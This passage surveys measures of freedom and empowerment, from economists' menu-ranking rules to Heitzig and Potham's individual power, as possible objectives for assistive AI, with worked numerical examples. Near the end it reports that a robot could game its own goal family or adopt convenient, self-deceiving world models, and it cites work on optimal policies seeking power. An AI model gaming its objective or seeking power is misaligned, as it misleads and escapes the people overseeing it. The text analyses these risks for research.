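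Effective empowerment also doesn't count opportunities that nobody has tried. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair stopped going to the upper floor of her library when the lift broke. Repairing the lift raises her ordinary empowerment immediately, but it raises her effective empowerment only if she tries to go up again. If she went up on one visit in twenty, the repair would add 0.29 bits for that choice. The assistant in Myers and colleagues' method learns by trial and error, so it would discover the benefit only if she tried the lift during training. The assistant is therefore least likely to help people with things they have given up on.

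The measure fails completely for a person who has one fixed goal and never hesitates. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action:

$$I(a_t^H;\, s^+\mid s_t) \le H(a_t^H\mid s_t)$$

If the state always determines what the person does, the right-hand side is zero. Someone who always walks straight to the same door generates 0 bits whether the door is open or shut, so the assistant has no reason to open it.

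Mistakes would raise the score. If the person went through the wrong door one time in ten, effective empowerment for that choice would be 0.47 bits, and preventing the mistakes would reduce it to zero.

Myers and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that people's goals vary and that their choices are partly random. The goals can vary over time in one person or between members of a population. Suppose four people share a building, and each always goes to a room that none of the others use. If the assistant calculates a score for each person separately, every score is 0 bits whether the doors are open or shut. If it pools their behaviour without recording who is who, the score is 2 bits when the doors are open, so the assistant has a reason to open them all.

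## Corrections that weight or filter states by preference

Effective empowerment reflects a person's preferences only through their habits. Economists dissatisfied with simply counting options proposed rules that rank menus using direct information about what people want. These rules require anything from a rough idea of what a sensible person might choose to a numerical value for every option. Most rank menu A (reading, walking and cooking) above menu B (reading, three dead switches and a step into traffic), but a few still rank B higher.

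To run the rules on both menus, suppose there are only these seven options in the world. The person always likes the three activities better than the switches, doesn't care which switch they press, and likes stepping into traffic least. Their order for the activities changes with their mood:

- reading mood: read, walk, cook
- walking mood: walk, cook, read
- cooking mood: cook, read, walk

### Valuing a menu by its best option

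Economists usually value a menu by its best option, a method they call indirect utility. Foster turns this into a score by counting how many of the world's options the best one beats or equals. In the walking mood, a walk beats or equals all seven, so menu A scores 7. The best option on menu B is reading, which beats or equals itself, the switches and the step into traffic, so B scores 5. In the reading mood, both menus contain the favourite and score 7.

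The switches and the step into traffic add no value because the person would never pick them. Indirect utility drops the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations and ranks one-option menus as the person ranks the options themselves. Under indirect utility, unlike counting, a menu that is at least as good as each of two others is also at least as good as the two combined, so no number of dead switches can rank above a good book.

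The rule needs to know only the person's favourite on each menu, but it gives every other option no value. In the reading mood, menu A ties with a menu that has only reading on it, so the score would not penalise an assistant for removing the walk and the cooking. If the assistant had mistaken the person's mood, it would remove what they wanted. Researchers turned to empowerment to avoid this problem with goal inference.

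### Counting what somebody might reasonably choose

Jones and Sugden in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu in 1998, proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person might have. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, set out one of the 1998 rules, which compares two menus in three steps:

1. On each menu, keep the options that are best there according to at least one reasonable ordering.
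2. Strike out any of these that no reasonable person would choose if it were added to the other menu.
3. Compare how many options are left.

If the three moods are the reasonable orderings, menu A keeps all three activities and menu B keeps only reading. The second step removes nothing, so A ranks above B, 3 to 1, and the assistant doesn't need to find out which mood the person is in.

The second step matters when one menu has an outstanding option. Suppose everyone would rather go to a concert than read or walk. After the first step, $\{\text{concert, read, walk}\}$ has one option left and $\{\text{read, walk}\}$ has two, as if adding the concert had reduced the person's freedom. The second step removes reading and walking from the smaller menu, because nobody would choose them with the concert available. The larger menu then has one option left and the smaller has none.

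The result depends on who counts as reasonable. If even one reasonable person liked pressing dead switches best, and didn't care which, all three would get credit again and menu B would win 4 to 3. If every possible preference ordering is reasonable, the rule just counts options. A strict list of reasonable preferences has the opposite fault, since it gives a person with unusual tastes no credit for the options they want most.

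Puppe had approached the problem from the other end in 1996, starting from judgments about freedom. An option is essential to a menu if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. Puppe and Xu compare two menus by pooling them and counting how many of the pool's essential options each one has. If $E(A\cup B)$ is the set of essential options in the pool, then:

$$A \succsim B \iff |E(A\cup B)\cap A| \ \ge\ |E(A\cup B)\cap B|$$

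where $\succsim$ means "offers at least as much freedom as". If an option is essential whenever some reasonable person would like it best, the pool of seven has three essential options. Menu A contains all three and menu B contains one. The proof that led to the counting rule now fails at its first step, which treated a walk and a dead switch as interchangeable. Under the new rule, two single options tie only if both would be essential on a menu made up of just those two, and the switch would not be.

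The definition doesn't specify which removals reduce freedom. It gives the counting rule if we assume that every removal does, and indirect utility if we assume that only removing the favourite does.

Puppe and Xu also describe a person who can't rank the options but can tell whether each is at least as good as some status quo. The essential options are then those that pass this test, or all of them if none passes. The test requires only one yes-or-no judgment per option. If the status quo is doing nothing, it excludes the step into traffic. The switches are a borderline case, because pressing a dead switch is about as good as doing nothing. If they pass, menu B scores higher, 4 to 3. If every option on a menu is a way to die, all of them count, so adding a second way to die increases the person's freedom by this measure.

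The essential-options rule can also rank menus in a cycle. Suppose everyone prefers a certain restaurant to any of three cafés, but reasonable people could disagree about everything else. The cafés then beat $\{\text{read, walk}\}$ by 3 to 2, $\{\text{read, walk}\}$ beats the restaurant by 2 to 1, and the restaurant beats the cafés by 1 to 0. An assistant that always moved the person to the menu with more freedom would cycle through the three menus forever. Puppe and Xu found this cycle, and the 1998 rule produces it as well. They prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ordering, with ties allowed, would pick out the same essential options on every menu.

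A numerical score such as empowerment can't produce a cyclic ranking. The obvious way to get a number is to count the essential options on each menu separately, but this brings back the problem with the concert, because adding it to $\{\text{read, walk}\}$ would lower the score from 2 to 1.

### Preparing for a change of mood

David Kreps analysed the value of flexibility in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that economists could measure freedom in this way. The person gets a menu before they know what mood they will be in, and chooses from it once they know. The value of menu $M$ is the value of its best option in each mood, averaged over the moods:

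$$V(M) = \sum_j p_j \max_{x\in M} u_j(x)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of mood $j$, and $u_j(x)$ is how much the person values option $x$ in that mood. Suppose the three moods are equally likely and, in each mood, the person's favourite activity is worth 10, their second 5 and their third 3, while a switch is worth 0 and stepping into traffic is worth −1,000. Menu A always contains the favourite, so its value is 10. The person always reads on menu B, so its value is $(10+3+5)/3 = 6$. A menu with only reading is also worth 6, so the other four options on menu B add nothing to its value.

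Unlike indirect utility, this gives a reason to value options that the person won't end up choosing. For example, the option of taking a walk is worth having because the person might turn out to want one. But somebody has to supply the probabilities and the values.

Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, uses neither. One menu offers more effective freedom than another if its best option is at least as good as the other's in every possible mood and better in at least one. By this test, menu A offers more than menu B. But many pairs of menus can't be ranked, and A and B become one of those pairs if there is even one possible mood in which the person would rather press a switch than do anything else.

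Foster also shows that, for Arrow's formula to agree with counting, every ordering of the options has to be equally likely and an option's value has to be the number of options it beats or equals. With seven options and no ties, a menu of $k$ options is then worth $8k/(k+1)$ on average, which gives menu A 6 and menu B about 6.67. On these assumptions, stepping into traffic is as likely as reading to be what the person wants most. Because empowerment agrees with counting when actions never fail, anyone who defends it as preparation for future wishes needs an assumption about those wishes that favors bad options at least as much.

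The formula also assumes that people know their mood before they choose. Foster describes a film fan who sometimes wants dance scenes and sometimes wants fights. A dance film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second, an action film is worth −3 and 3, and a third film is worth 0 in both. If the moods are equally likely and she decides on the night, a choice between the dance film and the action film is worth 4, and adding the third film doesn't change that. If she has to book in advance, the third film is the only one that can't have a negative value, so a cautious person might well want it on the list. An assistant using Arrow's formula would have no reason to keep it there.

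Options that a person will certainly never use get no credit for flexibility either. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, imagines a woman called Ann who is so loyal to the government that she would never criticise it. By this measure, the government could take away her right to criticise it at no cost to her. Sher therefore adds an "access value" for being able to bring about results with certain attributes, whether or not the person ever wants to:

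$$\nu(M) = \alpha\,\nu^*(M) + (1-\alpha)\,\nu^\circ(M)$$

where $\nu^*$ is the flexibility value, $\nu^\circ$ is the access value and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Sher proves that an overall value must be a weighted average of this kind if it has the same mathematical form as the other two and rises when either of them does. The result is also the flexibility value for an imaginary person who has some chance of wanting to criticise the government. Somebody still has to decide which attributes deserve access value and how much. Dead switches and steps into traffic get credit only if that somebody sees a point in them.

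### Combining the number of options with their quality

Ranking menus by both the quality of the best option and the number of options also gives unchosen options some value. Foster describes several rules that do this, including three that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied. The table shows which menu each rule ranks higher in two of the moods, using Foster's score for the quality of an option.

| Rule | Reading mood | Walking mood |
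|---|---|---|
| Average the best option's score and the number of options | B (6 to 5) | tie (5 each) |
| Compare the best options, and break ties by number | B | A |
| Compare the numbers, and break ties by the best option | B | B |
| Rank one menu higher only if neither comparison goes against it | B | no ranking |
| Compare the best options, then the second best, and so on until there is a difference | A | A |
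| Rank one menu higher only if it is at least as good at every place in the order | no ranking | no ranking |

The first four rules all favour menu B in the reading mood. They take into account which option is best but treat everything below it alike, so the dead switches and the step into traffic count as much as the walk and the cooking. Adding information about quality therefore doesn't help much if it covers only the best option.

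Another defect of averaging a menu's number of options with its best score is that adding the same option to two menus can reverse their ranking. Suppose one menu has three options and a best score of 7, and another has four options and a best score of 5. The first has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If both menus gain an option with a score of 8, the second has the higher average, 6.5 to 6.

The fifth rule gets both comparisons right because it also compares options below the best one. The second-best option is another activity on menu A and a dead switch on menu B. But the rule still counts any extra option as an improvement, so it would rank menu A higher with the option of stepping into traffic than without it. The last rule, which Sen proposed in 1991, can't rank the two menus because B has a fourth and a fifth option and A doesn't.

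Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, rate each option on several dimensions of welfare. An option adds nothing if another on the menu is at least as good on every dimension. For example, someone who can walk to work gains nothing from being able to hop there on one leg. On this view, the switches and the step into traffic add nothing to menu B if reading is at least as good for the person on every dimension.

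To compare the options that remain, Fayard and colleagues take the region $A^D$ of all combinations that some option on the menu matches or exceeds, and add up a quantity over that region:

$$\Phi(A) = \int_{A^D} \phi(v(a))\, da$$

The function $v$ gives the person's valuation of each combination, and $\phi$ sets how much more the highly valued combinations count. If $\phi$ is constant, only the size of the region matters, but if it rises steeply, the most highly valued combinations dominate.

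They illustrate the extremes with three menus that have two dimensions each, with $v$ as the sum of the two scores. Working out the integral for the same menus shows how much depends on $\phi$:

| Menu | Best option | $\phi = 1$ | $\phi = v$ | $\phi = v^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) only | 13 | 30 | 195 | 1,540 |
| Eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 9 | 36 | 204 | 1,302 |
| (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 35 | 210 | 1,476 |

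Each menu ranks first under one choice of $\phi$, although the options and the person's valuation of them do not change. This rule requires more information than any other from this literature: the dimensions, a score for every option on each of them, a valuation and a choice of $\phi$. It can also give credit to a harmful option that scores higher than the others on one dimension. For example, a dangerous drug that offers more immediate pleasure than anything else on the menu enlarges the region, however bad it is for the person's health.

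### Putting values into the empowerment score

Foster also mentions a weighted version of counting, in which each option has a weight and the score of a menu is the sum. This version is the easiest to translate into bits. Suppose again that every action has a certain result, so that empowerment is the greatest entropy the person could produce by choosing among the states. Give each state $s$ a value $v(s)$, also in bits, and maximise the entropy plus the expected value:

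$$\max_{p}\left[H(p) + \sum_s p(s)\,v(s)\right] = \log_2 \sum_s 2^{v(s)}$$

To see why, write $w(s) = 2^{v(s)}$ for the weight of a state and $W$ for the sum of the weights. The quantity in brackets is then equal to:

$$\log_2 W - \sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{w(s)/W}$$

The sum on the right measures how far the person's choices depart from the proportions $w(s)/W$. It is zero when the person chooses each state in proportion to its weight and positive otherwise, so the maximum is $\log_2 W$. If every value is 0, every weight is 1, and the formula gives plain empowerment.

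Now give the three activities a weight of 1, a dead switch 0.05 (a value of about −4.32 bits) and the step into traffic 0:

$$\text{menu A: } \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{menu B: } \log_2(1 + 3\times 0.05 + 0) \approx 0.20 \text{ bits}$$

Plain empowerment gave menu B 2.32 bits. Reading by itself would score 0, so the remaining 0.20 bits come from the switches.

Renaming the states now changes the score, because each value belongs to a particular state. If a chair causes pain that lowers the value of every state by 2 bits, the score falls by 2 bits even though the person can do as much as before. Sen's menu of three good options also no longer ties with his menu of three bad ones.

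When actions can fail, mutual information takes the place of entropy:

$$\max_{p(a)}\left[I(A;S) + \mathbb{E}[v(S)]\right]$$

This corrects the earlier comparison, in which a reliable dead switch added far more than a treatment that worked half the time. With a weight of 0.05, the switch adds 0.04 bits instead of 0.58. The treatment still adds 0.09 bits if a cure is worth the same as the patient's other results, and 0.58 bits if a cure is worth 3 bits more.

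Small weights can still add up, and forty dead switches would give menu B the same score as menu A. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the switchboard and the four rooms, suppose that each flip of a switch multiplies the weight of a sequence by 0.05. Over three steps, the doors now score 3.70 bits and the switchboard 1.30. But the switchboard's score grows in proportion to the number of steps, and from 14 steps onwards it is the higher of the two again. Any weight above zero only delays this, so a designer who wants to prevent it has to be certain that the switches are worth nothing.

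### The exchange rate between value and bits

Adding value to entropy requires a common unit. In the formula, raising the value of every option by 1 increases the total as much as doubling the number of equally good options. A single option with a value of 10 therefore scores the same as 1,024 options with a value of 0. Somebody has to choose how many bits a walk or a cure is worth, because information theory doesn't determine it.

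The decision can change the ranking. In the flexibility example, the values in the reading mood are 10, 5 and 3 for the activities, 0 for a switch and −1,000 for the step into traffic. Multiplying them by an exchange rate $\beta$ converts them to bits.

| $\beta$ (bits per unit of value) | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 2.32 |
| 0.2 | 2.91 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 10.06 | 10.00 |

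Menu B scores higher until the exchange rate $\beta$ reaches about 0.14. At $\beta = 0.1$, the step into traffic already gets almost no credit, and B scores higher only because of the switches. At high values of $\beta$, only the best option matters, so the menus almost tie, as they do under indirect utility. Raising $\beta$ therefore moves the score from the counting rule toward the best-option rule. Choosing $\beta$ is similar to choosing the coefficient that Du and colleagues put in front of human empowerment.

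A designer could try to estimate the rate from people's judgments. Most participants in Ferreira and colleagues' survey thought one excellent hospital was better overall than three mediocre ones. The formula matches their judgment if the excellent hospital is worth at least $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits more than each of the others. This gives only a lower limit for most participants in one comparison, and a rate that fits hospitals may not fit careers or evenings out.

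### When an option should count against a menu

An option's weight $2^{v}$ can't be negative, however low its value $v$. A terrible option can lose all its credit, but adding it never lowers the score. Menu B gets 0.20 bits with or without the option of stepping into traffic, so an assistant comparing the two versions would have no reason to put up a fence.

The formula has this property because it rewards variety for its own sake. Suppose a person can only read, at a value of 0, and then gains the option of stepping into traffic, at a value of −10 bits. The total of expected value and entropy is highest when the person steps into traffic about once in 1,000 choices. This lowers expected value by 0.0098 bits but adds 0.0112 bits of entropy. The gain exceeds the loss for every finite value, because the formula uses the frequency that maximizes the total.

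In *Dichotomous preferences and power set extensions*, the economists Arlegi and Dimitrov (2008) divide all objects into good and bad and rank sets by how many of each they contain. Borm, Hendrickx and Dimitrov (2003) also studied rules based on these counts in *Good and Bad Objects*. The simplest rule that penalizes bad objects subtracts their number from the number of good ones. Under this rule, menu A scores 3, but menu B's score depends on whether the switches are classed as good or bad. If they are bad, B scores $1-4=-3$, and if they are good, it scores $4-1=3$ and ties with A.

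With only two categories, a dead switch classed as bad counts the same as a fatal accident. A menu of reading and three dead switches would score −2, while a menu of reading and stepping into traffic would score 0.

Subtracting value for bad items clearly makes sense when a person receives everything in the set, as when one rotten fish spoils a hamper of food. But a person choosing from a menu takes only one item and can leave the rest, so a further reason is needed for why an unwanted option does harm. The two most plausible reasons are that the person might choose it by mistake or be tempted by it.

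The value-weighted formula can represent errors if their frequency is a fact about the person and not something that the formula is free to choose. Suppose someone who means to read steps into traffic with probability $q$. Relative to a menu with only reading, the change in the score is:

$$H(q) + q\,v$$

where $H(q)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the error happens, and $v$ is the value of stepping into traffic. The change is negative if $v$ is below $-H(q)/q$. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the limit is about −11.4 bits. An option with a value of −20 bits would then lower the score by 0.009 bits, and the assistant would have a reason to put up the fence without looking ahead to later scores.

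This calculation still penalizes errors too little, because the $H(q)$ term raises the score when the person's mistakes are unpredictable. A mistake is not an exercise of control, so a designer could reasonably drop that term. Every option worse than reading would then lower the menu's score in proportion to how often the person chose it by mistake. For a dead switch at the same error rate, the reduction is a negligible 0.004 bits.

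Temptation can make a menu worse even if the person never gives in. Consider again the man who wishes he could stop gambling, and suppose he always stays at home. An evening there is worth 10 to him when the betting shop is closed but only 7 when it is open, because he has to resist going. An assistant that only watched what he did would see him stay at home in both cases, so it would have to find out another way, most simply by asking him, that resisting is hard for him.

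For a neighbour who enjoys an occasional bet and finds it easy to stop, the same shop modestly improves the available options, so no fixed list of good and bad options could be right for both people.

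## Counting attainable goals instead of reachable states

Heitzig and Potham propose a measure called individual power in place of empowerment. The robot starts from a list of goals that a person might conceivably have and works out how likely the person would be to attain each one. It never forms a belief about which goal the person actually has, and nobody has to sort options into good and bad.

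### From chances of success to bits

In this framework a goal is a set of states. "Be at the concert", for example, is the set of all states in which the person is at the concert, whatever else is true. The person's capability $C_g(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well they would do at attaining goal $g$ from state $s$:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is outside } g \text{ and nothing more can happen} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

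Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Capability is the chance of success, reduced a little for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the person has an 80% chance of getting to the concert in two steps, their capability is $0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.65$.

The chance of reaching a goal depends on how the person would behave if they had that goal. The robot needs a model of this behaviour, so unlike channel capacity, the measure can allow for the person's mistakes.

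Individual power adds up the capabilities over the list of goals, which is the goal family, after raising each to a fixed exponent $\zeta$ above 1:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power (here and below, $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that delay makes no difference). Uncertain goals count for less. With an exponent of 2, a 50% chance contributes 0.25 to the sum, so four such goals count the same as one certain goal, which gives 0 bits. The noisy panel from the first section, on which each of four buttons lights its own lamp half the time, gives 1 bit of empowerment but 0 bits of individual power if each lamp is a goal.

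### What the axioms require

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the counting rule. Two of the axioms matter most for worthless and harmful states. Coverage requires every state to belong to at least one goal in the family. Neutrality requires power to depend only on how many goals the person can attain with each level of capability, not on which goals they are.

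The remaining axioms fix the shape of the formula. Raising any capability must raise power, adding an unreachable goal must not change power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher. With neutrality, these conditions make power depend on a sum with one term per goal. Delaying all goals equally must not change the ranking, so each term is a capability raised to an exponent. That exponent is above 1 because of a preference for reliability, which means that making a likely goal more likely counts for more than raising an unlikely goal's probability by the same amount. Finally, power must add up across two worlds that don't interact, which produces the logarithm.

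If every goal is either certain or out of reach, these axioms correspond to Pattanaik and Xu's, with goals in place of options. Neutrality gives the same power to everyone who can attain only one goal, just as indifference between no-choice situations gave the same freedom to all one-option menus. A further attainable goal always adds power, as a second option always added freedom. The counting rule therefore applies to goals, and individual power is measured by the number of goals a person can attain.

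The axioms don't determine how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly on grounds of symmetry. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If chance picks the outcome and the person has no influence, the formula gives $2(1-\zeta)$ bits, which is −2 when $\zeta = 2$. But individual power can't be negative if the family satisfies coverage, because the person's present state then belongs to some goal, which contributes 1 to the sum. The symmetry argument therefore relies on a case that coverage rules out.

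### How worthless and fatal outcomes regain their credit

Suppose each result on a menu is a separate goal. Menu A (reading, walking and cooking) then has three attainable goals and 1.58 bits of individual power. Menu B (reading, three dead switches and a step into traffic) has five attainable goals and 2.32 bits. Empowerment gave the same scores.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result, which also covers actions that can fail. If each terminal state (a state in which the interaction ends) is its own goal, the exponent is 1 and the person is fully rational, then individual power is at least as large as empowerment. A rational person uses the best action for each goal, so their individual power is $\log_2 Z$, where

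$$Z = \sum_s \max_a p(s\mid a)$$

Let $q(s)$ be the largest probability that any action gives to state $s$, divided by $Z$ so that the values add up to 1. For every way of choosing actions:

$$I(A;S) \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)} \;\le\; \log_2 Z$$

The left-hand step holds because mutual information compares each action's results with the actual mix of results, and comparing them with any other distribution gives a larger number. The right-hand step holds because $p(s\mid a)$ is at most $Z\,q(s)$. For the panel with two reliable buttons and a third that lights its own lamp half the time, $Z$ is 2.5, so individual power is 1.32 bits, compared with 1.09 bits of empowerment.

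An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 lowers the score for uncertain results. Individual power is then at least empowerment minus a noise penalty, $(\zeta-1)H(S\mid A)$. When results are certain, this penalty is zero, so a fatal action gets full credit whatever the exponent.

The penalty doesn't distinguish a cure from a dead switch either. With an exponent of 2, adding a treatment that works half the time to two reliable results adds 0.17 bits, while adding a switch that always moves adds 0.58 bits. The treatment adds more only if nobody lists the switch's position as a goal.

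The single goal "anything at all" is enough to meet coverage, because every state satisfies it. Coverage therefore doesn't require worthless or harmful states to be listed individually, although it may seem to. The table adds the "anything at all" goal to four different families and assumes that the person never makes mistakes.

| Other goals in the family | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven results separately | 2.00 bits | 2.58 bits |
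| Reading, walking, cooking | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Reading, walking, cooking, being hit by a car | 2.00 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Doing something enjoyable (any of the three activities) | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

All four families satisfy coverage, and the formula treats every goal in them alike. Menu A scores higher under the second and third families because the designer left out the switches. Under the third, being hit by a car adds as much to menu B as a walk would. Neutrality means the designer can't give it less weight, only leave it out or merge it into a broader goal. But after merging, a person who can do any of three enjoyable things gets no more credit than a person who can do only one, as the tie in the last row shows.

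So the objection about bad options still applies unless the goal family already accounts for them. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard example, too, individual power favours the open doors because the goal family consists of rooms rather than patterns of switches.

A person's power can also fall when they attain a goal, even though the formula counts goals instead of states. A person in the hub who can enter any of the four rooms has 2 bits of power if the rooms are the only goals. Once they enter the room they wanted, that goal still contributes 1, but the others are out of reach, so their power drops to 0. The formula gives the same credit for having attained a goal as for being certain to attain it.

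### Too many options

Individual power does improve on empowerment in its treatment of people who make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a person. Each option leads to a different result and each result is a goal. The person picks the option they want with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the exchange rate between value and bits.) At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become more certain to pick correctly. The remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong options. Individual power is then:

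$$I(k) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best number is $e^3 - 1 \approx 19$. The next table compares several menu sizes at these settings.

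| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 bits | 5.32 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the number of options grows, so a robot that maximised it would offer as many as it could. Individual power peaks and then falls, because the person has trouble choosing among too many options.

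With an exponent of 2, the best menu may still seem too long, because most people would choose correctly from it only slightly more than half the time. A more rational person gets a longer menu, which cancels the advantage of being more rational. At $\beta = 5$, the best menu has about 147 options. A larger exponent shortens the menu, while an exponent of 1 puts no limit on its length, because adding an option always raises the score.

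The measure also gives credit for making options easier to use. If better labels on the 19 options raised $\beta$ from 3 to 4, the chance of picking correctly would rise from 53% to 75%, and individual power from 2.40 to 3.43 bits. Empowerment would stay at 4.25 bits. Heitzig and Potham similarly prove that a robot maximising their measure has a reason to commit in advance to a known course of action, because a person who doesn't know what the robot will do can plan badly. Channel capacity doesn't depend on what people believe, so maximising it gives the robot no such reason.

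None of this depends on whether the options are any good. At $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, with every result a goal, menu B still beats menu A by 1.80 bits to 1.31. But combining a model of mistakes with a well-chosen goal family has an effect that few of the earlier corrections had. If reading, walking and cooking are the only goals, menu A scores 1.31 bits and menu B scores −0.52. Reading by itself would score 0, so the switches and the step into traffic now count against menu B. (Adding the goal "anything at all" would raise all three scores without changing their order.)

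The switches and stepping into traffic count against menu B equally, though. In this model, someone on menu B who means to read has a 4% chance of pressing each switch and the same chance of stepping into traffic. Either mistake means they fail to read, and the one-step score reflects only that failure. The robot distinguishes between the mistakes only if it also considers what the person can attain afterwards, as it does when deciding whether to provide the means of self-harm.

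### A chain from attainment to empowerment

A person who can attain many different goals must have some control over what happens, so there should be a link between individual power and empowerment even for other goal families. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved one in November 2026. It passes through goal revelation, which is how much the course of events would tell an observer about the goal the person was pursuing, and through realised influence, which is how much information the person's actual actions carry into those events. In any given state:

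$$\text{floor from individual power} \le \text{goal revelation} \le \text{realised influence} \le \text{empowerment}$$

Empowerment is at least as large as realised influence because it is a maximum over every way of behaving, including the way the person actually behaves. Realised influence is at least as large as goal revelation because the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. Any difference between these last two comes from randomness in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, so they are equal for someone who pursues each goal in a fixed way.

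The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If there are $N$ equally likely goals, this guess is right with a probability of at least $c = 2^{I}/N$, where $I$ is individual power. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, limits how uncertain the observer can be if their guesses are usually right. It gives a floor of

$$\log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

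where $h(c)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is correct. (If $c$ is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero.) As individual power approaches its maximum of $\log_2 N$, so does the floor. The proof requires that no course of events satisfies two goals and that the person hasn't already attained one at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore drop coverage, and without it individual power can fall without limit.

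None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The switchboard has high empowerment and no goal revelation. Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. In the two-goal interface with swapped results, the person gets the opposite of their goal, but an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the result. The table is for the case where the person has only the two actions and the exponent is 1.

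| | Working interface | Swapped interface |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining the goal | 90% | 0% |
| Individual power | 0.85 bits | $-\infty$ |
| Floor | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Realised influence | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no quantity that stays the same when the goals are swapped can guarantee any level of success. A better estimate of the information a person sends therefore can't repair empowerment. A repaired measure has to depend on whether the result is the one the person wanted.

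Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that an operator could calculate from records of a system in use. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose people want one of four rooms, reach the right one 90% of the time and otherwise reach none. The lower bound is then 1.50 bits, and the true value is 1.8 bits. But a system that always sent people to a wrong room would also score 0.42 bits, because consistent failure still provides some information about what a person wanted, so an operator would have to check the success rate as well. They recommend the calculation for monitoring only, since rewarding a system for its own measurements would corrupt them.

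The chain is a reason to prefer individual power to empowerment, because high individual power guarantees some control but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that the person can attain anything they want. The guarantee covers only the goals on the list, so if the list consists of ways to die, high individual power means that the person can reliably choose among them.

### Who writes the list of goals

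Every goal counts equally, so the score depends on how the list divides goals up. A person who can make tea gets 0 bits if "have tea" is the only goal. If the list has a separate goal for tea in each of eight cups, the same person gets 3 bits. The near-identical washing powders raised the same problem. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separately specified family of goals could be misspecified or manipulated, since some goals may come in many more variations than others or be much broader.

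Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power can "game" the choice of its own goal family. A robot that could split one attainable goal into 1,024 versions would gain 10 bits without helping the person. They examine this failure and a possible repair in a separate manuscript. They don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

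Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the separate list by making every possible state a goal. If the possible futures branch like a tree, individual power can then be calculated with a single formula that works backwards from the last step, without summing over goals. But this brings back the credit for bad states in full. The person with three safe actions at each of three steps has a tree of $1+3+9+27 = 40$ states, counting the present one. A fatal fourth action adds 13 deaths, which raises individual power by 0.41 bits, from $\log_2 40 \approx 5.32$ to $\log_2 53 \approx 5.73$. This is about eight times the increase when empowerment counts only end states.

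The paper's main proposal is to derive the family from what large language models have learned about the world and about the goals people generally have. This would probably leave out most switch patterns and wouldn't require data about any particular person. It would depend on a judgment about which goals people have, so the robot's score would be only as good as that judgment.

A robot could also deceive itself about human behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the 2026 work, warned that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and lead to wishful thinking, particularly about people. The later paper extends the warning to goal families. In the menu example, a robot that took $\beta$ to be 5 when it was really 3 would offer 147 options and credit the person with 5.2 bits, but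 the person would find the right option only 12% of the time and have 1.1 bits.

### Averaging over possible rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a related measure to study when AI agents would gain from acquiring power. They also treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, but each goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A state can therefore be better or worse for a goal instead of simply attaining it or not. The power of a state is the average, over a probability distribution of reward functions, of the best result an agent could get from there:

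$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

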